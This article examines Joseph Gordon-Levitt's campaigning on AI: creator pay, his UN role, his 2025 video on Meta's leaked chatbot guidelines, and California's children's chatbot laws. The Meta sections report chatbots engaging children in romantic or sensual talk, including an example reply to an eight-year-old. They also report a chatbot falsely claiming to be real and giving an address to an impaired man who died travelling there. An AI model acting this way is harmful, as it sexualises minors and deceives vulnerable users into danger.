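# Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI companions, children and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

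## Who Gordon-Levitt is and how he came to campaign on AI

Joseph Gordon-Levitt is an American actor and filmmaker, known for *Inception* and *500 Days of Summer*, who has called since 2023 for new laws governing the companies that build AI. He drew wide attention in September 2025 with a New York Times video attacking Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over chatbots that held intimate conversations with children. The next month he signed the Statement on Superintelligence (the Statement), a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement. Since 2026 he has also held an unpaid United Nations post as Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance.

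In the Statement, superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that acts as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. Engagement optimisation means tuning a product to hold attention for as long as possible, usually to sell advertising. Gordon-Levitt worried about engagement optimisation years before he spoke publicly about chatbots.

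### HitRecord and the turn against the platforms

For more than a decade Gordon-Levitt ran HitRecord, an internet company he co-founded. It was an online community whose members built on one another's drafts to make films, songs, books and television shows. When a project earned money, its contributors received credit and a share. Fritz, in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the actor who split his profits fifty-fifty*, puts that share at half and the number of collaborators in the thousands. According to TechCrunch's report on his remarks at CES, a technology trade fair, the company later raised venture capital, and he sold it to MasterClass, an online-course business, in 2022.

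He still cites HitRecord as an example of a business that paid many people for work they made together. It is also why he distrusts companies' goodwill. In *Your digital self should belong to you* (2025), an interview he gave at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon and published himself, he said that investor-backed firms cannot put the public good ahead of profits because a competitor would step in if they did. He sees little point in shaming these firms and wants laws instead.

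At the Sundance film festival in January 2026, in a conversation he published as *Hollywood Reporter: Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI, Filmmaking, and the Need for Guardrails*, Gordon-Levitt recalled that in 2010 he had been as optimistic about social media as anyone. His view changed when he read *Who Owns the Future?* by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier while playing the whistleblower Edward Snowden in a film. Lanier criticized a business model in which a company gives its product away, charges advertisers, keeps users engaged for as long as it can and influences them on the advertisers' behalf. The 2016 US election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a consultancy's political use of Facebook data, made the problem clearer to him.

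Gordon-Levitt now applies Lanier's account to AI almost unchanged. He argues that many of the companies are the same and that the newer ones follow the same plan: "Hook you, keep you, serve you ads." He equates the algorithm that picks the next YouTube video with the one that picks a chatbot's next word. But a language model first learns to predict text, and it becomes a device for holding attention only if its developer then tunes it, or the product around it, on measures such as time spent or return visits. Many AI firms also charge subscriptions. The comparison fits an advertising-funded companion chatbot far better than it fits a paid coding tool.

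### The argument for paying people whose work trains AI

His first large intervention on AI was about pay. On 26 July 2023, with Hollywood's actors and writers on strike, the Washington Post published his article *If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you*. He took as his model the residual, a payment that actors, writers and directors receive when someone shows their production again. Fox News reprinted long extracts from the article, and a rebuttal, the Garrison Center's *Almost Everything's Residual, But Not Everyone Is Owed Residuals*, quotes its opening claim. The reasoning runs as follows:

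1. Generative AI can produce nothing until a developer has trained it on huge quantities of existing material, which it recombines.
2. People made that material.
3. When the AI's output earns money, those people therefore deserve part of it, much as the cast of a repeated programme does.
4. The workers whose jobs AI threatens are the same people who produced the data, so the payments would bring relief where it is needed.
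5. Technology companies and studios have no incentive to pay unprompted, so the law must make them.

His example was a program that makes a feature film at the click of a button, having learned from past films whose makers get nothing. He extended the principle to doctors, engineers and anyone else who works at a computer. TheWrap reported that, on television that week, he spoke more about the camera operators and sound mixers he works with than about his own livelihood.

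In October 2023, at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference, he made the same point by criticizing the phrase "artificial intelligence". He called it a "sleight of hand" that makes people ignore the humans behind the product, in remarks excerpted in RightsTech's *Meet Hollywood's AI Doomsayer*. He has since adopted the researcher Divya Siddarth's alternative, "collective intelligence". By Web Summit in November 2025, he was saying that the models contain no intelligence except that of the people whose work trained them. This is a much stronger claim, and he doesn't need it to argue that those people should be paid, because it is enough that the models would be worthless without the data.

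The dispute is over whether that dependence creates a debt. The Garrison Center rejected the idea outright in a piece whose title sums up its argument that nearly everything draws on something earlier and not everyone can collect. A novelist learns from other novels and owes their writers nothing beyond the price of the books. Gordon-Levitt's answer in Lisbon was that anyone may remix his work, but whoever makes money from it should share that money. Taken literally, this rule would require the novelist to share too.

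His argument about incentives is stronger because it doesn't require a theory of ownership. He imagines two fifteen-year-olds in Mumbai using AI in a bedroom to make a film that looks as good as *The Avengers*, which he would welcome. But if the film succeeds, an AI company could train its next model on it without paying them, which would reduce the reward for making something good. The argument still depends on a prediction about how creative people will behave when they can no longer earn money from their work, and he offers no figures to support it.

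By June 2025 he had widened the claim from work to personal data. That month he told Axios that using artists' work for free to train AI was "not a punk rock thing" (*Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, 2025). Three weeks later he spoke in Lillestrøm, Norway, at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. He said that people should own their writings, voices, connections and ideas, and should get a share of any value a company draws from them, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening Ceremony* (2025). He argued that the market alone would not bring this about, and pointed to two decades in which governments had largely left social media unregulated. He also warned about a bill in the US Congress that would have barred all fifty states from making new AI laws for ten years.

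#### How payment could work

Gordon-Levitt conceded in 2023 that the residuals he proposed would require technology that did not exist. In December 2025 he published an outline of how the system could work, *If AI businesses use your content or data, HOW should you be paid?* A company would need people's opt-in consent before training on their material, and a dominant platform could not punish those who declined. Contributors could restrict how their material was used, for instance by ruling out pornography or political advertising. They would receive continuing payment at prices they could set themselves, individually or through guilds. Outside auditors would check the company's records, and penalties would cost it substantially more than compliance.

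For each output, the system would first establish the revenue earned, then put part of it into a "Payment Pool". Gordon-Levitt leaves the fraction open but cites YouTube, which passes roughly half its advertising revenue to creators. The system would then rank the training material by how much each item had contributed to that output, and higher-ranked items would receive a larger share of the pool.

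Contributors' pay depends almost entirely on the ranking. In an invented example, an output earns ten cents and half goes into the pool. If those five cents are divided equally among 100 million contributors, each gets half a billionth of a dollar. If the ranking instead gives half the pool to the ten works that mattered most, each of them earns a quarter of a cent, and a work that matters that much to a million outputs earns $2,500.

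Gordon-Levitt acknowledges that today's systems cannot do this, but says that credible technologists think someone could build one that does. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, has also called on developers to trace AI output back to its original creators, as BBC Science Focus' *You could get paid for everything you've ever posted online, says scientist* reports. But YouTube is an easier case than he allows. A video has a known uploader and its own advertising revenue, whereas a chatbot's answer under a flat monthly subscription has no price. The sketch also doesn't explain how people could set their own prices while a formula divides a fixed pool.

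Three researchers have proposed a cruder scheme that might arrive sooner, called a "learnright". Eastwood's *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training* describes it as a right to license one's work for AI training and claim some of the revenue. Such a licence could work without tracing every output. US law has not settled whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or "fair use", the exception that permits some copying without consent, and Gordon-Levitt deliberately sets that question aside in his sketch.

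Gordon-Levitt objects to the lump-sum deals that some news organisations have signed with AI companies, because the companies pay only once and are forgiven for what they have already taken. At a conference that Fortune (2025) reported on, he warned of a system in which technology companies take "100% of the economic upside" and the people behind the data get "0%". The deals do not quite fit that description, since they pay news organisations something.

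Gordon-Levitt says Silicon Valley usually responds by pointing to China. In Lisbon he described a private meeting at which a prominent technologist argued that companies had to take creators' work and had no time to arrange payment, or the United States would lose the race. Gordon-Levitt saw a "kernel of truth" in this but rejected the analogy with the atomic bomb. He said AI is advancing bit by bit, and there will be no "Hiroshima moment" when one side wins. A few weeks earlier, he had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which concerns AI that could outperform everyone at nearly everything. Concern about such AI is compatible with expecting gradual progress and no decisive moment, though the two are in tension.

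### The Creators Coalition on AI

On 16 December 2025 Gordon-Levitt and seventeen others launched the Creators Coalition on AI. In *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI* (2025) he credited the idea to Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Movieguide's *Who's Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?* lists the other founders, including the actor Natasha Lyonne, the producer and former Academy president Janet Yang, and Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors. More than 500 people, from actors and executives to film crew, signed in support at the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026).

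The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists the coalition's aims, beginning with consent and fair pay for training data. The founders also want protection for jobs in the industry, safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse, and a continuing place for human creativity. Gordon-Levitt expects to pursue these aims through public pressure and collective action, perhaps lawsuits, and eventually legislation.

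None of this amounts to opposition to AI. downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* quotes the founders crediting the technology with a "capacity to unlock genuine creative progress", and Gordon-Levitt sees the threat in the business practices of the big AI companies. One signatory, Ben Affleck, uses generative AI in film-making, as The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026) notes. A group that includes studio executives and directors who already use the tools could hardly have agreed on a ban. Even this moderate position has not prevented division among creators. Gordon-Levitt titled a January 2026 conversation with Kwan in his online newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, "The AI debate is fracturing the creator community".

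### The United Nations post

The UN announced Gordon-Levitt's appointment as its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance on 17 March 2026. The Internet Governance Forum, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs services, designates the advocate. His two-year term runs from February 2026. The forum's *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* describes a voluntary outreach role in which he attends forum and UN events, publicises digital policy questions, works with the forum's national and youth branches and may raise funds where the UN authorises it. He does not make policy or represent the UN. The forum itself cannot make rules, since governments, companies and civil society groups meet there for discussion rather than negotiation.

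Two days after the announcement, the libertarian magazine Reason attacked the appointment in *Social Media Panic Lands Joseph Gordon-Levitt a U.N. Gig*. The United Nations (2026) had said the role was meant to strengthen public understanding of how digital technologies shape "everyday life, rights and opportunities", but Reason described it as making Gordon-Levitt one of the UN's chief advocates for regulating social media. The article criticized his lobbying against Section 230, the 1996 US law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, and argued that many child-safety bills endanger free speech and privacy. It also cited a 2022 Pew poll in which 32 percent of teenagers said social media had a mostly positive effect on them and 9 percent said it had a mostly negative one. Reason added that the role would "likely be symbolic".

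Reason was right about the formal powers. Its paraphrase of the job goes beyond the UN's wording but describes Gordon-Levitt fairly well, since he said in his own video about the appointment that "governments need to get in the game". The poll is weaker evidence because it asked teenagers to judge the effect on themselves, and it was about social media, before companion chatbots had become common among them.

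He has used the post much as that video suggested he would. In July 2026 he sent a message of under three minutes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva that the UN General Assembly had convened. He asked for AI policies that are effective, enforceable and fair (UN Web TV, 2026, *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance*). He is blunter outside UN settings. At a TIME magazine dinner in September, he said of today's AI companies that the law "should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *'The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down'*). When the New York Times asked him in October why anyone should listen to an actor, he told people not to and referred them to the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, offering himself as a shortcut for those who would rather not do the reading.

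TIME put Gordon-Levitt on its 2026 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He is directing *2034*, a Netflix thriller about AI that features Rachel McAdams and is due in 2027.

He also wrote a TIME article with the actor Mark Ruffalo, according to RadicalxChange's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*. He has campaigned for legislation as well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Actor, Director, UN Global Advocate for "Human-Centric Digital Governance"*.

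| Date | Intervention |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Washington Post article on paying people whose work trains AI |
| October 2023 | Remarks on the phrase "artificial intelligence" at Tech Live |
| Autumn 2024 | TIME article with Ruffalo against Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a California AI bill |
| June 2025 | Speech to the Internet Governance Forum in Norway |
| September 2025 | New York Times video on Meta's chatbots and children |
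| October 2025 | Signs the Statement |
| December 2025 | Payment sketch; launch of the Creators Coalition on AI |
| January–February 2026 | Backs a Utah bill on AI and child safety; calls in Washington for an end to Section 230 |
| March 2026 | UN appointment |
| July 2026 | Message to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| September–October 2026 | TIME dinner speech; New York Times interview |

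## The 2025 video on Meta's chatbots and children, and Meta's reply

On 30 September 2025 the Opinion section of the New York Times published a short video in which Gordon-Levitt talks back to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Gordon-Levitt had first written the piece as a journal entry and filmed a longer version. He posted that version in HitRecord's *I co-starred with Mark Zuckerberg in a new video*, where he explains that the Times recut it to make it "shorter and snappier".

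Gordon-Levitt began with a talk Zuckerberg had released in July about a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning AI that helps people reach their goals, make things and be better friends. He said some of it would make people more productive, but a lot of it might be "more personal in nature". Gordon-Levitt replied that this phrase was presumably Zuckerberg's name for what happens when Meta's chatbots "get sexual with underage users". According to Deseret News, he then read out two exchanges from leaked Meta guidelines, one involving a high-school student and the other an eight-year-old. He said that one of his own children was eight and that it was hard to describe how angry this made him. He called what such children receive "synthetic intimacy", the closeness a chatbot imitates and a user may come to feel, and said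 nobody yet knew how many had already experienced it.

He also accused Meta of putting profit first. In the Times version, he offers little more than a jibe that Zuckerberg thinks superintelligence will lead to "lots and lots of money". The longer cut adds an argument he draws from Lanier, that Meta will build its "personal" AI to do what its social media platforms already do. This is a fair inference from Meta's business model, but it isn't proof. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained the guidelines, said in Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that flirting was built into Meta's companions and that he thought the goal was engagement. He also said it was still unclear how digital companions would make a lot of money, and described an industry in a hurry to find out what its technology was for, so the guidelines could have come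 from haste rather than greed.

Meta and other technology companies had funded new super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, to hold off AI regulation. Gordon-Levitt ended the video by asking Americans not to vote for any candidate of either party who took that money. We Got This Covered's *Hollywood A-lister exposes how Meta's AI preys on young kids* reports that he expected the states to act before Washington and told viewers to find out who was running in theirs. In a longer cut, he also called for Zuckerberg, and "arguably everyone at Meta who approved that document", to stand trial for child abuse.

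### What the guidelines permitted

Reuters had published its report on the guidelines on 14 August 2025, and Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reproduces it. The guidelines, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used them to decide which replies to accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Horwitz explained to Hendrix that a reply was acceptable if it gave the trainers no reason to adjust the model, even if it wasn't a good reply.

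These standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness. Gordon-Levitt read out two sample replies. In one, the chatbot plays a romantic partner to a user who mentions being in high school. In the other, it admires the body of a user who gives an age of eight. The standards prohibited a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but treated the reply to the eight-year-old as permissible under that rule.

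According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept other passages that Reuters had asked about and declined to share the revised document.

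"Erroneous" is a strange word for a rule that came with worked examples and a stated rationale. According to Horwitz, Meta's position was that its senior policy staff had never meant to authorise the rule. That is possible, since an approver may not have read every sample in such a long document, but it doesn't make the approval more reassuring. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), sent the day after the Reuters report, the Republican senator Josh Hawley told Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records and complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they became public.

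#### What chatbots have said to children

The exchanges in the video are examples written for trainers. Reuters did not report that any real child had received them, though a viewer could easily think one had. The Reuters article does cite earlier reports about real conversations. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had found sexually suggestive Meta chatbots that resembled children. Stone's remark about enforcement also implies that some conversations had broken Meta's policies.

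Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, examined Meta AI and judged its companion versions unsafe for anyone under 18. It found that the safety systems failed when teenagers were most vulnerable, and that the chatbot helped plan dangerous activities while dismissing genuine requests for support. Torney (2025), testifying for the organisation in the Senate two weeks before the video, said that Meta AI and other chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to the young. Such tests can show that a product fails but not how often it fails with ordinary users, and Gordon-Levitt was right that only Meta could provide that figure.

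The case Reuters documented most fully was that of an adult, Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey whose thinking had declined after a stroke. In March 2025 he set out to visit a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died of his injuries.

Gordon-Levitt's central claim, that Meta approved rules permitting intimate conversations with children, is correct. Other reporting supports his statement that its chatbots "get sexual" with minors. But in the subtitle he gave the piece in his own journal, he describes Meta's algorithms as "designed to prey on kids". This goes beyond the evidence, because permitting a reply doesn't show that Meta designed its chatbots to produce it.

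### What Meta has changed for teenagers

Within weeks of the Reuters report, Meta barred teenagers from some sexualised chatbot characters and limited them to characters about education and creativity. Its spokeswoman Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines were inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

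A fuller plan followed in October 2025. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to block particular AI characters, turn off one-to-one chats with all of them, and see the topics their teenagers discussed. Adam Mosseri runs Instagram and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. They also said that replies to teenagers should contain nothing out of place in a film rated for ages 13 and up. (Meta later added, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, that the association had not endorsed these settings.)

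On 23 January 2026, before those controls arrived, Meta said it would cut off teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. It gave no date for their return, and teenagers kept the general Meta AI assistant. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the Texas attorney general were both investigating the company at the time, and New Mexico's child-safety case against it was about to go to trial. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of the trial.

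In April 2026, Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers raised with the AI inside its social apps. On 5 October, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reported that Meta had extended this to the separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn on supervision can see the topics from the past seven days, but not the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting. In November, Meta expanded its use of AI to guess users' ages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026), Meta will apply teenagers' settings to Instagram accounts it suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, even if they carry an adult birth date. Holt (2026), in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*, adds that Meta will use the technology more on Facebook and Threads.

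These restrictions are substantial, and suspending AI characters was drastic. But the video probably deserves little credit for them, since the first came before it and the January pause came amid investigations and a lawsuit. The parental view also has an obvious gap, because a list of topics might include "school" or "weekend plans" without showing that the chatbot was flirting. The teenage settings don't protect an eight-year-old, who is too young to use Meta AI under the company's rules and can reach it only by evading the age limit. Gordon-Levitt's case for legislation rests on the fact that all of these measures are company policy, which Meta can change again.

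### Stone's reply and the OpenAI connection

Stone answered the video on X the next day. He accused Gordon-Levitt of making "a bunch of inaccurate claims" and asked why anyone should treat an actor and filmmaker as qualified to comment on AI. He suggested the answer must be that Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, had sat on the board of OpenAI, which he said the Times had buried in the video's last two seconds. The post appears in TheWrap's *Meta Suggests Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Against Its AI*.

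Only the charge of inaccuracy bears on what the video claimed, and the post did not identify any inaccurate statement. It would have been hard to find one in the central passage, because Gordon-Levitt was quoting a document that Meta had authenticated and Stone had disowned. The video was open to smaller corrections that would not have affected its argument about children. For example, Gordon-Levitt says that the man who coined "superintelligence" thought it would probably end in human extinction. He seems to mean the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the word with a 2014 book but did not invent it.

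It is reasonable to want the OpenAI connection disclosed, since OpenAI competes with Meta, but the connection is weak evidence of a motive. McCauley was one of the board members who removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Altman returned within days and McCauley lost her seat, so by the time of the video she had been out of the company for nearly two years and was on bad terms with its leadership. The Times told the New York Post that this was a guest video for a section that publishes many viewpoints, and that the "indirect and non-pertinent" connection was clearly disclosed and had no bearing on the piece. The connection was disclosed, though on Stone's account few viewers would have noticed the disclosure.

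In June 2026, press reports named Gordon-Levitt among the attendees of Dialog, a private conference linked to the investor Peter Thiel. He replied that he had gone to two of the conferences, had never met Thiel and thought engaging with opponents was sometimes productive, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Addresses Ties to Peter Thiel's Secret Society* (2026).

In October 2026, the Times itself raised Stone's question about qualifications again, asking why anyone should listen to an actor. The A.V. Club reports that Gordon-Levitt pointed people to Russell and Bengio, and told the paper that much of what needs to happen is communication, which is essentially what acting and film-making are. This is a sensible answer when he is passing on other people's arguments, and reading out a leaked document takes no special training. It is a weaker defence of his claims about child development,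 because neither Russell nor Bengio is an authority on children.

### Whether chatbots stunt children's empathy

Those claims have become a larger part of his case. At the Utah AI Summit in late 2025 he called human relationships "the bedrock of any civilization" and said they contain more than any chatbot can offer. He feared that AI could do more harm than good to children, including his own, and that it might leave people lacking empathy (eWeek, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Warns AI May Leave Us 'Lacking Empathy'*). In the October 2026 interview he listed the decline of empathy among his main worries and said companies were training AI models to "hijack your intimacy" (Ray 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*).

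At the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025, Gordon-Levitt argued that dealing with other people helps form a young brain's neural pathways, whereas a chatbot supplies a "fake" interaction meant to serve ads. Fortune reports that he drew on conversations with Jonathan Haidt, the New York University psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt compares children's brains to tree roots, which take the shape of whatever they grow around. But his comparison is about smartphones, and evidence about phones does not necessarily apply to a machine that converses.

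Gordon-Levitt applies the same reasoning to toys with built-in chatbots. At the Fortune event, he likened their algorithms to slot machines, and before Black Friday 2025 he warned parents on Instagram that such toys run on "the same attention-maximizing algorithms" as the most addictive social media. Daily Dot's *Don't let them do these things* describes the video, in which he compared AI toys with traditional ones. His warning is too broad to apply to every AI toy, because a manufacturer that sells a doll once, with no ads or subscription, gains little from keeping a child talking. One that charges by the month has a motive much like Meta's.

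Gordon-Levitt partly agrees with the usual objection that parents need to parent. In a post on HitRecord, he wrote that parents should do all they can to keep children off "predatory, addictive algorithms", then asked whether they could carry 100 percent of the responsibility or whether it also made sense to have laws. The Meta affair supports his point, since no parent could have known what the guidelines allowed until Reuters published them. A parent who replied to the post gave the further example of a school that sent two young children home with iPads on which the family could not set any controls.

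Gordon-Levitt was less careful with opponents at the Fortune event. He asked, "Are you in favor of erotic content for 8-year-olds?", suggesting that anyone who resisted regulation must be. Stephen Messer, a technology executive in the audience, objected that privacy concerns had wrecked the American facial recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt answered that opponents of regulation often use bad laws to argue against all laws, but he accepted that the issue was complicated and called for a middle ground.

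#### The evidence on loneliness

A Common Sense Media survey that Senator Edward Markey cited in a letter to Zuckerberg found that 72 percent of US teenagers had tried a companion chatbot at least once, but that figure doesn't measure how many rely on one. Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI covered dangerous replies, not whether chatbots gradually damage children's empathy.

The largest recent study, by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported the results in November. A third of respondents said they had an AI companion, and 68 percent had asked AI for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person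 friendship.

About 7 percent of the sample had no strong in-person friendship, and 33 percent used AI companions. Even if everyone in the first group used a companion, at least 26 of every 33 companion users, or nearly four in five, also had a close friend in person. This is evidence against the idea that most users have replaced their friends with chatbots. It doesn't rule out harm, because a person can keep a friend but see less of them.

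The link between chatbot use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations. Chatbots may make people lonelier by replacing time with others. Lonely people may turn to chatbots. Or something else, such as social anxiety or a move to a new town, may cause both. A survey taken at a single moment is not enough to tell which explanation is right. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* mentions a separate survey that gives some support to the second explanation. In that survey, teenagers with fewer social connections were the most likely to seek companionship from a bot.

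ConnectSafely, an online safety nonprofit, also summarises a study by MIT and OpenAI researchers that followed nearly 1,000 adult ChatGPT users over time, which gets closer to showing cause and effect. Emotional engagement with the chatbot was rare except among a small group of heavy users, and higher daily use went with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat each day. The finding about heavy use is therefore still a correlation, and lonelier people may have chatted longer.

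Neither study measured empathy. A lonely person can be highly empathetic, so even proof that chatbots cause loneliness would not establish what Gordon-Levitt fears. The participants in both studies were also well past early childhood, the age at which his argument about developing brains would matter most. Testing his argument would mean following young children with and without a companion chatbot or an AI toy for several years, and measuring how well they recognise and respond to other people's feelings.

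## The laws he backed in California, Utah and Washington

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after the New York Times published the video about Meta, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another. Gordon-Levitt thought Newsom should have signed the one he vetoed instead. In early 2026, Gordon-Levitt lobbied in person for a bill in Utah and another in Congress.

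### California: two chatbot bills and a veto

The vetoed bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. The harms summarized in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) include encouraging a child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday (2025). As first introduced, the bill would also have restricted facial recognition and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*.

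The bill Newsom signed, SB 243, lets minors use companion chatbots but sets rules for the companies that offer them. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, they must remind minors of this and suggest a break. They must also have a protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. CalMatters (2025) reports that they must also take "reasonable measures" to keep sexually explicit material from children. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

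Suppose a companion chatbot sends a sexual message to a fifteen-year-old once in a million conversations. The company could argue under SB 243 that its precautions were reasonable. Under AB 1064, the question would have been whether the company could foresee that its product was capable of sending such a message. With a language model, it nearly always could, because no developer can test every conversation.

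Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. He supported the bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that California could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) noted that the technology industry had made the same criticism in advertisements, articles and letters.

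#### The industry's objections and the sponsors' answer

The industry set out its case most fully in a letter to Newsom, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote on behalf of several business groups. Its main complaint was about the definition of a companion chatbot, which had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship and do three things:

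1. remember earlier conversations in order to personalise later ones;
2. ask emotional questions that the user had not prompted;
3. keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

CCIA argued that nearly every chatbot does the first and third. It considered the second so vague that it might cover a bot that asked whether a user needed anything or prompted a child to keep a journal about their feelings. CCIA also warned that companies would have to check every user's age, which would reduce privacy, and that plaintiffs in private lawsuits would stretch the law's wording. It thought the bill was probably unconstitutional, citing the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

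CCIA's objections about the constitution and journaling are serious, but other parts of its letter are weaker. It offers a technical support bot as an example of a harmless product that the bill might cover, even though it had already thanked the legislature for exempting customer service bots. Its worst-case estimate, that the state would lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax, assumes that California would miss out on most of AI's contribution to economic growth, which a law on children's companion chatbots seems unlikely to cause.

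Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who wrote AB 1064, answered that the bill targeted the most harmful features, including erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools. The definition gives her some support, because a mathematics tutor that never asks how a child is feeling would fall outside it. But a general assistant such as ChatGPT can be both a tutor and a confidant, and its developer would have had to block its use as a confidant or keep minors out altogether.

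Supporters of AB 1064 also thought SB 243 was too weak. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, at first supported SB 243 too, but withdrew its support for SB 243 after amendments exempted video games and smart speakers. Axios reports that the bill's protections for minors apply only where a company has "actual knowledge" of a user's age, which gives the company a reason not to find out. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom could have signed both bills. Bauer-Kahan and Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, had supported each other's bills and hoped he would.

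#### Gordon-Levitt's explanation of the veto

Gordon-Levitt called SB 243 a "do-nothing bill" full of loopholes, in a video that TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'* quotes at length. The law does have loopholes, but it also requires a suicide protocol, so "do-nothing" is unfair. He also said that, weeks before the deadline for signing bills, Google, Meta and OpenAI had launched super PACs "worth hundreds of millions of dollars" to attack candidates who might regulate AI. He guessed that the veto came from Newsom's fear that they would spend that money against him when he ran for president.

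The largest of the super PACs, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta announced one for California's state elections the same month. Gordon-Levitt had earlier said that about $200 million was committed to two of the new super PACs, according to Deseret News (2025). Tech Oversight California, a campaign group cited by Newsday, estimated that technology companies and their coalitions also spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills.

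This shows that the industry had the means to frighten a politician, but not that it frightened Newsom. He had vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024, a year before these committees existed, so they aren't needed to explain his caution. He also signed SB 243 over the objections of TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and OpenAI. Gordon-Levitt did present his account as a guess ("I guess Mr. Newsom was scared"), but he had no direct evidence of Newsom's state of mind.

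#### The 2026 laws

Newsom's later conduct also counts against the accusation. In his veto message, he promised to develop a bill on children and AI in 2026 that would build on SB 243. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks led a new bill, SB 1119, which the state Senate passed 39 to 0 in May and the Assembly passed on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September with twelve other bills on children's online safety.

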